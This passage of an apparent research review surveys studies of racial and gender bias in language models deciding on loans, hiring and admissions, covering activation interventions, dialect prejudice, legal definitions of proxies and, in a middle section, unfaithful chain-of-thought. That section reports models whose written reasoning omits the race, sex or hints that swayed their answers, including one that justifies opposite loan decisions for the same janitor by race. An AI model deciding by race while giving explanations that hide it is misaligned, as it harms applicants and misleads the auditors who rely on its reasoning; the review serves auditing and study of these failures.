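*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) finds that, across the leading methods, edits that change the target attribute more completely also tend to disturb other attributes more. Edits that replace one value of the attribute with another were more reliable than edits that delete the attribute, which is a reason to prefer replacement. One can measure the disturbance by probing for other attributes before and after the edit.

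The bank's main worry is that a direction for race also encodes wealth or postcode. Its auditors could learn the direction from a sample in which Black and white applicants have similar incomes and live in the same areas, then swap values along it only between applicants matched on those inputs. They should also check that probes for income and postcode give the same readings after the swap. If the score still changes and random directions have no comparable effect, income and postcode are unlikely to explain the change, though any characteristic the auditors did not match still could.

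## What have interventions on language models found in hiring, admissions and lending?

A language model can read a loan application and answer "approve" or "deny" without having been trained on data about borrowers. Researchers have given such applications to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and edited the models' activations to test whether race affects the answers. Most of the applicants are invented, so two applications can differ only in a name or a university.

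### Race inferred from a name

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, come closest to testing race as an intermediate step. They treat the race that a model infers from an applicant's name as a variable inside the model and search for the activations that encode it. They used two small models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. In the admissions task, the model reads an applicant's first name, grade average, number of extracurricular activities and number of strong recommendation letters, then answers yes or no on admission to one of 20 US universities. In the hiring task, which covers 40 jobs, the model reads the applicant's name, years of experience, highest degree and referrals. The study uses 100 names for each of four racial groups.

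Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma admitted 62 per cent of applicants with white names and 50 per cent of equally qualified applicants with Black names. LLaMA hired 83 per cent of applicants with Asian names and 50 per cent of those with white names. These figures don't show how often language models discriminate, because Nguyen and Tan deliberately chose prompts that produced racial differences. With other wordings, the models sometimes showed no bias, and sometimes accepted or rejected everyone.

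To locate the variable, they used distributed alignment search, which looked for a swap of activations with the same effect as swapping two applicants' names. At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the two swaps gave the same answer in Gemma 85 per cent of the time for admissions and 84 per cent for hiring. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best result for LLaMA was 72 per cent.

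This is good evidence that information from the name reaches the point where Gemma decides, but weaker evidence that the information is about race. The search was for anything that reproduces the effect of changing the name, and a name can also suggest sex, age or social class. The part found in Gemma is large too, at 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it could carry more than race.

Nguyen and Tan then tried to neutralise race by giving every applicant the average value in this subspace. The table shows the percentage of applicants accepted before and after, for Gemma in admissions and LLaMA in hiring.

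| Names | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | LLaMA, before | LLaMA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.0 | 59.5 | 83.0 | 19.8 |
| Black | 49.8 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Latino | 51.8 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 54.5 |
| White | 62.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 84.5 |

Their measure of bias is based on how much decisions vary when the same qualifications appear under names from different groups. Bias fell by 58 per cent in Gemma's admissions decisions and by 38 per cent in its hiring decisions. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, it rose by 41 per cent and the order of the groups reversed completely. Giving everyone the same value for race should remove its effect, not reverse it, so the edit must have done something else as well. It may have produced activations unlike any that LLaMA normally has. Gemma's results show a milder version of the same problem, since applicants with Black names ended up about 5 points ahead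 of those with white names.

Two of the control tests also call for caution. Deleting 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject every applicant in both tasks, so the amount deleted may explain why it rejected every job applicant when the race subspace was deleted. Averaging Gemma's entire activation at the same place, which removes the race information there along with everything else, lowered the bias in admissions by only 12 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat it as a warning sign when editing a learned part of an activation has more effect than editing the whole. This result may not indicate a problem, though, because averaging everything also removes the model's information about qualifications at that position, which could make the decisions more sensitive to whatever later layers pick up from the name.

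### Whether the same signal serves other tasks

If Gemma used a single representation of race for every decision, the subspace learned from admissions should also work for hiring. Nguyen and Tan found that it partly did. Averaging over the admissions subspace reduced hiring bias by 63 per cent and raised the acceptance rate by only 4 points. But swaps between individual applicants transferred poorly, and those that used the hiring subspace for admissions did little better than chance. Averaging is an easier test to pass because disturbing only part of a signal can weaken its effect.

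The method failed when the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence. Averaging over the original subspace then cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41 to 4 per cent. A subspace learned from lists worked moderately well on sentences, and Nguyen and Tan call this asymmetry puzzling. None of LLaMA's subspaces were useful in a new setting.

They also tried stating the applicant's race instead of giving a name. Gemma then admitted only 19 per cent of white applicants, compared with 57 per cent of Black, 68 per cent of Asian and 71 per cent of Latino applicants. Because Gemma had favoured white names, this result is hard to reconcile with a single internal variable for race that affects admissions in one direction. Names and stated race may affect the decision by different routes, or names may affect it partly for reasons other than race.

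Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, also found that models reuse some neurons related to race or ethnicity across very different texts. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of text, machine-written toxic statements about minority groups and sentences from hospital notes. For each set, they trained probes to recognise race or ethnicity. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe and made words associated with the group more likely. Among the neurons found with both sets, one in Mistral promotes words such as "Black" and "African", and one in Llama promotes "Chinese" and "Beijing".

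This is compatible with the patchy transfer between admissions and hiring. Neurons near the end of a network help choose the next word, and one that promotes a group's name is likely to align with any probe for that group. Hu and colleagues also chose neurons associated with such words, which makes overlap more likely. Nguyen and Tan looked for activations that change a decision about an applicant, and those activations could depend much more on the task.

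The intervention by Hu and colleagues has a similar limitation. They gave each model a clinical note that mentioned only a language or country and asked it to classify the patient as white, Black or Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Forcing the neurons linked to the wrong label to push strongly against it corrected all of the targeted errors in Qwen, about 80 per cent in Llama and 75 per cent in Mistral. But the models had only three possible answers, so suppressing the wrong one left two. Race was also the final answer, not an intermediate step. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, which they list as a limitation.

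In the same study, the Llama neurons for "Asian" found from indirect cues, such as a patient's language, were more active than those found from explicit racial labels. Yet intervening on the neurons found from explicit labels changed more answers. How strongly a neuron responds is therefore a poor guide for auditors trying to judge how much it influences the output.

### A university as the cue

Some applications contain no name but still reveal something about the applicant's race. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five models what interest rate to offer on 197 simulated mortgage applications, based on real ones from 2019. Each application came in two versions, which differed only in whether the applicant had attended Brigham Young University, where less than 1 per cent of students are Black, or Howard University, a historically Black institution. The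 models ran without randomness, so any difference in the rate came from the change of university.

The table gives the average extra interest for Howard graduates in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The short version of the application included only a credit score and the university. The full version added details such as income, debts and loan size. The last column comes from a separate test in which the full application stated the applicant's race.

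| Model | Short version | Full version | Share of full applications with different rates | Extra interest for Black applicants, race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 4 | 7% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 16 | 14% | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 1 | 11% | 14 |
| Command R | −13 | 12 | 51% | 23 |
| Command R+ | 24 | 12 | 26% | 16 |

With full applications, all five models charged Howard graduates higher rates on average. As a benchmark, Cook and Kazinnik use the gap of 6.5 basis points between minority and other borrowers from a study of real mortgages, and the difference was larger than that in three of the models. But even the most sensitive model gave both versions of an application the same rate about half the time.

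The two universities differ in religion, region and cost as well as race. A model could also associate them with different rates of loan default, the kind of college-level information that Earnest's scoring model used openly. To check that the models connected the universities with race, Cook and Kazinnik derived a direction from pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". In all five models, the universities' names pointed in opposite directions along it. This confirms that the models associated the universities with race, but not that this association changed the interest rate.

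They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations for one group of applicants. In the full applications, the average difference between the two universities' graduates, ignoring its sign, fell from 16.2 to 7.0 basis points in Llama 70B and from 22.1 to 17.4 in Command R. Mistral's difference stayed at 1.3. However, Cook and Kazinnik chose the edit's strength, its sign and the group it applied to so as to minimize the difference on these same applications. With that procedure, almost any direction that can raise or lower interest rates might have narrowed the gap. It would be useful to compare the results with those from random directions, and to test the edit on applications that weren't used to tune it.

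The way a model responded to race also depended on the question and on the role it was given, so a single measurement of how much it uses race would miss these differences. In a simple test that stated the applicant's race, Mistral charged Black applicants with low credit scores more interest, but it was also more confident about approving their loans. Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants when the prompt said it was a white loan officer, and 37 basis points less when the prompt said it was a Black loan officer.

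### Equal decisions from different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a model whose decisions barely depended on applicants' names. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, county and loan terms, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. It gave the two applications different answers in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. Its confidence was also about the same for both groups.

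Inside the model, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and finally suppresses. But they also found that the difference was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in step with the activations as a whole. The final drop may also be partly due to scaling, because language models of this type rescale their activations before producing an output. The two groups' activations pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than in earlier ones, which isn't what one would expect if that layer were removing the signal.

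To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations for individual applicants. Without steering, the model approved 32 of the 100 applications with white names. Steering these 32 towards the pattern for Black names in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of them into denials at the highest strength. Steering applications with Black names towards the pattern for white names had much less effect. Steering also turned few of the model's original denials into approvals.

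The asymmetry suggests that the effect isn't just general damage from a large edit, since an equally large edit in the opposite direction had less effect. But results differed between models, so they don't show a prejudice common to all of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was most effective on applications with Black names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it didn't reliably change decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, more than half of Llama's probability went to responses other than the two permitted answers, which suggests that the edit had made the model incoherent.

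The size of the intervention matters most for interpreting these results. Multiplying the difference by 40 makes it about 40 per cent as large as the activation, far larger than any change of name would produce. Changing the name itself, which tests a difference of natural size, altered the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs. Tripathy and Buckmann have therefore shown that Gemma would respond to a much stronger version of this signal. Whether that counts as latent bias or only as potential for bias, it is different from showing that the model uses race when it assesses real applications.

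They ran two further tests to show that the signal concerns race. First, they steered with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But these differences were also much smaller, so the same multiplier would have produced weaker steering. Second, they took the differences from late layers, where steering had little effect, and added them at layer 24. The difference from layer 46 reversed every approval when multiplied by only 10, but it was much larger to begin with, so the same multiplier would have produced stronger steering. Scaling all the differences to the same size before adding them would make both tests more informative.

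Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race using sparse autoencoders. At the four layers they examined, the candidate concepts that differed most between the two groups had no recognisable connection to race. They suggest that information about race may be spread over many concepts, or that an autoencoder with about 16,000 concepts may be too coarse. The autoencoder might also lose a difference of only 1 per cent when it approximates the activations. An auditor who relied only on this tool would have found no sign of race, although steering showed that the difference between the groups could affect decisions.

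### Perceived competence

Race might also influence a decision through another variable, such as how competent the applicant seems. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this variable in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged each model's activations over sentences in which a person claims expertise, then subtracted the average over sentences in which a person admits to being a beginner. An applicant's or user's competence score is how far the model's activations lie along the resulting direction.

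In one experiment, the models answered 2,000 work-related questions from 20 professions, and the user then mentioned a personal characteristic, such as being a woman or having a low income. Steering towards higher user competence made the answers harder to read, as one would expect if the models were treating the user as an expert. Gemma-2-2B gave higher competence scores to users who described themselves as white or Black than to Hispanic or Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender, so Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model.

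The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. According to the caption to the chart of these results, there were no significant differences by gender or race, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper's description of the scores. The differences also varied in direction from model to model, and several favoured groups that usually face discrimination.

In their second experiment, on hiring, they gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, each with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The task was adapted from work by Karvonen and Marks on reducing bias. The table shows how steering along the competence direction affected the percentage of candidates hired.

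| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Neither did the internal competence scores, according to Fuentes and Mueller's appendix, although their main text presents hiring as another case of an internal difference that does not show in a model's behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the four groups' average scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The evidence for hidden bias therefore comes from the question-answering experiment, not from hiring.

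Llama's results also show why steering can't establish how a model normally decides. Steering towards "novice" more than halved Llama's hiring rate, but the direction didn't explain its decisions without steering, when the candidates it rejected often had higher competence scores than those it hired.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree most obviously about whether a name changes the decision at all. Nguyen and Tan found a gap of 12 percentage points in Gemma's admissions decisions, while Tripathy and Buckmann found one of 0.13 points in mortgage decisions by a later, larger Gemma model. The results differ partly because Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that produced a gap. The models, names and tasks were different too, so we can't tell from these two studies whether newer models are fairer. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant gap, but they could easily have missed a difference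 of a few points, because with only 111 CVs, the margin of error for each group in the smallest model was about 9 percentage points either way.

The form of the answer may also matter. A small influence can change an interest rate by a few basis points without being large enough to reverse a yes-or-no decision. This could help explain why Cook and Kazinnik found differences in every model. It can't explain the parity that Tripathy and Buckmann found, because they also measured the model's confidence, which would have shown smaller effects.

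The studies also disagree about who benefits. Gemma 2B favoured white names, LLaMA 3.2 favoured Asian ones, and most of the lending models charged Black applicants more. By contrast, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. Gemma's contrasting reactions to white names and to the word "White" suggest that some of this disagreement comes from how the attribute is signalled. A model that has learned to avoid open discrimination may treat an explicit label as sensitive and overcorrect, but treat a name as an ordinary detail. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

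The studies' findings about how a model stores race differ but are compatible. Tripathy and Buckmann could reverse decisions by pushing along a single direction, Nguyen and Tan needed hundreds of dimensions, and Hu and colleagues found individual neurons linked to race but concluded that the information is widely distributed. A strong push along one direction can change an answer even if that direction carries only a small part of the information, but reproducing the exact effect of a different name requires capturing most of it.

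### What the models learned race for

An instrumental intermediate must have been useful for some other objective during training. The main training objective for these models was predicting text, and tracking race could well help with that. The words likely to follow a mention of Howard University differ from those likely to follow a mention of Brigham Young University, and some of the difference concerns race. When a model reads a mortgage application, it uses associations it learned for predicting text. The interventions show that those associations affect its decisions, or could if they were stronger. They don't show that any model learned to track race because race helps predict who will repay.

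A bank trains its own model on past repayments, so training tends to remove a dependence on race that makes its predictions worse. A general-purpose language model doesn't get this feedback. It might charge Black applicants more because its training text contains accurate statistics about default or because it contains prejudice, and the extra charge may not match any real difference in risk.

Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate prejudice from reliance on group statistics. They see the models' systematic disadvantaging of one group as evidence of prejudice, but a model that relied on group statistics would do the same. They also note that the gap generally narrowed when the application contained more financial information, as it should if the model had been using race to fill in missing facts. Consistent with this explanation, the penalty for attending Howard fell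 from 42 to 4 basis points in Llama 8B, but it rose from 1 to 16 in Llama 70B.

Researchers could adapt Brown and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment to test whether a language model learns about race because it helps with the lending decision. They would train copies of the model on loan records that differ in how well race predicts repayment. Starting every copy from the same pretrained model would separate what the new training added from what the model already had.

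The closest existing evidence comes from comparing models before and after instruction training. Fuentes and Mueller found that this training generally raised competence scores but barely changed the order of the groups, which suggests that much of the pattern dates from pretraining. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* attributes more to the later training. In its comparison, that training shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and those of race and gender towards higher odds. Tripathy and Buckmann also attribute the equal treatment in their mortgage test to instruction training, but they could not compare results before and after it because the untuned version of Gemma approved every application regardless of credit risk.

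## Does a model's written reasoning show that it relied on the attribute?

Interventions on activations require access to a model's parameters, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release for their main commercial models. A bank that uses one of these models to assess loan applications can still read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. If race affected the decision, the bank might hope to find it mentioned there.

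A model can rely on an applicant's race without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The model may settle on an answer as it reads the application and then write a justification. Or race may affect the reasoning itself, for example by making the same debt seem more or less serious. The model computes each word from the whole application, including details it never mentions.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They adapted questions from *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark for social biases. Each question describes two people or groups who differ in one attribute, such as age or religion, and asks something that the description doesn't settle. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) summarises the evidence from these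 questions as showing that language models rely on social biases that their explanations don't acknowledge.

In an example modelled on that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited skills or character in more than 80 per cent of cases and age in more than 60 per cent, but never cited gender. They define faithfulness as the correlation, across a question's concepts, between how much changing a concept shifts the model's answers and how often its explanations cite it.

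Newer models have also left race and gender out of their written reasoning. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen CVs under instructions not to discriminate. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. For the 63 CVs where changing the candidate's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, the model's reasoning never mentioned either attribute. Gaps also appeared in open-weight models when the only cue was a college affiliation. Neutralising directions for race and gender in the models' activations shrank these gaps, which suggests that the college mattered partly as a sign of race.

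### Searching for biases that a model doesn't mention

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes concepts that might affect the decision.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or emphasises the concept and one that removes it or plays it down.
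3. The model under test decides on both versions. Some decisions will differ by chance, so a statistical test checks whether significantly more of them change in one direction than in the other.
4. A further model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. If it finds the concept cited as a factor in more than 30 per cent of them, the method drops the concept.

Arcuschin and colleagues call what remains an "unverbalized bias", using "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions and found 52 such biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender biases all favoured women, and the racial or ethnic biases all favoured minorities. The table gives examples.

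| Model | Task | Favoured applicants | Gap in approval, in points | Changed decisions where the reasoning cited the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Ethnic minorities | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loans | Minority religions | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Admissions | Women | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Hiring | Spanish speakers | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loans | Formal writers | 4.4 | 2.4% |

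In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, and it rejected him. When the application described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

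The study doesn't establish what share of all biases go unmentioned. For six of the models, the method dropped about 80 per cent of the concepts because they appeared too often in the reasoning, in many cases before it had tested whether they had any effect. The seventh, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned concepts most often. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But when assessing loans, it sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a remark as a citation, so it can miss an attribute that affects the model's decisions even though the model calls it irrelevant.

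It is unclear whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to disclose what it relied on. On loans, the method dropped almost identical shares of concepts for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and for a counterpart without that training. Tests that plant a hint in the question give more favourable results. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), R1 acknowledged one kind of hint in 59 per cent of the answers that the hint had changed, compared with 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training. R1 never acknowledged another kind of hint. Race and sex also differ from planted hints because a model may have learned not to discuss them.

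### When the model needs its reasoning

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that omissions like these occur when a task is easy enough to answer without reasoning, because the model can then justify an answer it has already reached. They expected the reasoning to be informative when the model needs it to get the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using thyroid diagnoses that the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of getting right without reasoning.

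They deleted the sentence stating the patient's sex and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. If p₁ is the success rate with the sentence and p₀ the rate without it, then sex must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

A model that is right 50 per cent of the time with the sentence and 40 per cent without it has an R of 0.2. For Qwen3-8B, R averaged at least 0.19, yet the reasoning almost never used sex as a reason. This average covers only patients for whom the sentence raised the success rate by more than 8 points, so the average across all patients would be lower.

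Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the patient's sex affected the answer separately from the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and added the sentence stating it to the prompt only once the answer had settled. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, even though the written reasoning didn't mention it. Sex was helping the model reach the right diagnosis, which shows that a model can leave an attribute unmentioned even when it serves a legitimate task. The experiments used models of at most 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

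Reasoning can also make a model's decisions less stable. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, changed the sex or race in records used to predict income, reoffending and credit-card default. They ran three reasoning models on 41,404 pairs of records, with and without reasoning. Reasoning created 3,508 differences between the paired answers and removed 620. However, the average gap between groups changed little, and in no consistent direction, which suggests that reasoning did not strengthen a general preference for one group. Long reasoning may instead magnify the effect of any small change to the prompt. Changing an irrelevant detail in the same records would help to test this. In a related comparison, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that changing candidates' demographics altered the hiring shortlists of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol no more than running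 the models again did.

Searching a model's reasoning for prejudiced language doesn't reliably show whether it relied on the attribute. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found correlations below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) annotated 257 chains of thought and found that openly biased statements were only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), the five models estimated salaries 1 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male version of a CV, but the tone of their written rationales barely differed between the male and female versions.

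### Can a model set aside what it knows?

If the reasoning doesn't mention race, one could ask the model to ignore race, or to say what it would have decided without knowing the person's race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested how well GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B can do this. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. A blind version of each decision left out both attributes and referred to the person as "they".

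They measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Stating race and gender shifted this by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, ignoring direction. If the chance of "yes" started at 50 per cent, upward shifts of those sizes would raise it to 79 and 98 per cent. They might not reverse an answer the model was nearly certain of, and some of the change may come from the different pronouns. The table shows how far the answers were from the blind ones under various instructions.

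| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three only partly reduced the average differences between groups, and both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, those differences were no longer statistically significant, but individual answers were still far from the blind ones. Although these tests used one-word answers rather than written reasoning, they are good reason to distrust a model's claim that it would have made the same decision without knowing someone's race.

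Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 per cent. When told only not to discriminate, the models almost never used it. Under the "ignore" and "didn't know" instructions, GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender in its questions, but it often left in "he" or "she".

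To test the method with proper redaction, the researchers supplied the redacted question and the copy's reply. Both models mostly adopted the reply. Their answers came closer to the blind copy's answers than under any other method, with no significant preference for any group. An auditor can also check the record of exactly what the copy was told. But a blind copy can still infer race from clues such as a college or a postcode.

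### Dialect

Dialect is one such clue, and models can react to it very differently from how they describe the group associated with it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version that had the same meaning, as well as unpaired tweets in both dialects. They gave models one text at a time, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts the models associated with the writer.

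When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated writers of African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When defendants were already guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of those who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English.

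Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for direct questions about African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for the dialect, which is not a significant change. They conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. A more modest reading is that the training corrected statements about race but did not change reactions to dialect. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

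These experiments don't show that the models used race as an intermediate step. A model could have learned to associate the dialect itself with ignorance or crime, without first inferring that the writer is Black. The adjectives resemble stereotypes of African Americans that Americans reported in the 1930s, and a general aversion to dialect or non-standard writing didn't adequately explain the results. Some connection with race is therefore likely, but that connection could be in the training text rather than in the model's calculation.

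The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with ratings on a scale and reported that the bias grows when a model compares the two versions directly. An employer ranking applicants makes this kind of comparison. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the design to housing decisions and four varieties of English. However, a language model wrote some of its dialect sentences, which may not match how people write.

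### What an auditor can conclude

The value of a chain of thought as evidence depends on how often the model mentions an attribute when it matters and when it doesn't. Claude's reasoning cited religion in about 12 per cent of the loan decisions that changed with it. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that religion did or didn't affect a particular decision, and assumes, generously, that Claude never cites religion when it has no effect. If the reasoning doesn't cite it, the probability that religion mattered is

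(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

So the lack of a mention lowers the auditor's estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent. Under this assumption, a mention would prove that the model used the attribute, but real models also mention attributes that have no effect. If Grok mentioned race equally often whether or not it affected the decision, the auditor could learn nothing about use from a mention. A mention is a reason to test for use by changing the attribute and comparing decisions over many applications.

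Auditors should also keep the full reasoning, not just the explanation in the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found, using a rough keyword count, that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged planted hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. When a model infers an attribute, the auditor has to vary the clues instead of the label. Changing only the names on applications would not have revealed the reaction to dialect.

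## What makes a feature or an internal variable a proxy?

Auditors who establish that a model's output depends on something that tracks a protected attribute may still disagree about whether the model uses a proxy, because they define the word differently. Two examples illustrate this. A life insurer is not allowed to use genetic information, but its model charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. A bank is not allowed to use race, but its model scores applicants partly by postcode.

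Both features have what Tschantz calls capacity and use. Membership reveals something about a person's genes, postcode reveals something about race, and the models' outputs depend on them. But features that few people would call proxies can also have both. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a test for the gene variant that causes it. The variant is associated with race, so the test result has some capacity to reveal race, and the prediction depends on that result. Yet the model uses the result because it bears directly on the disease, so it would be odd to call it a proxy for race.

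The sickle-cell model lacks a link between capacity and use. Tschantz calls this link capacity-induced use, meaning the model uses the feature because the feature reveals the attribute. He finds it in the work of Prince and Schwarcz, who devised the support-group example.

### Usefulness that comes from the attribute

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a practice is useful to the decision-maker "at least in part" because it burdens a protected group more. It also happens without intent, when the protected attribute helps to predict something the firm may legitimately want to know and the firm's other data don't capture that information more directly.

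In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the insurance example, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Charging members more would harm people with a genetic predisposition to cancer, and probably African Americans too. Prince and Schwarcz consider membership a proxy for genes but not for race. If the model were given applicants' genetic predispositions, membership would probably stop predicting claims. If it were given their race instead, membership would predict claims as well as before, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

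Whether postcode counts as a proxy for race under Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on the words "at least in part". Hellman describes their account as requiring that a feature predict the target "only" because it correlates with the attribute. Postcode would then not be a proxy for race, since it also tracks wealth and income, and she counts this against the account. Her reading has some basis. Prince and Schwarcz's check on the support group is whether membership stops predicting claims altogether, and Tschantz also takes them to mean that the attribute explains the whole connection. But their definition allows the attribute to explain just part of the connection, and they cite Pope and Sydnor's point that a postcode can partially stand in for race when a model leaves race out.

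Whether postcode is a proxy for race can depend on how "proxy" is defined, as the bank that lends in Eastside and Westside shows. Its repayment rates, 82.5 per cent in Eastside and 87.5 per cent in Westside, fitted one town where only postcode mattered and another where only race did. They also fit a third town, where the repayment rate is 4 points lower for Black borrowers than for white borrowers in the same postcode, and 3 points lower in Eastside than in Westside for borrowers of the same race. The Black share of borrowers is 50 points higher in Eastside, so race accounts for 2 points of the 5-point gap between the postcodes, and postcode for the other 3. On Hellman's reading, postcode is not a proxy for race in this town, because it would still predict repayment if the model knew each borrower's race. On the wording that Prince and Schwarcz use, it is a proxy, because two fifths of its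 usefulness comes from race.

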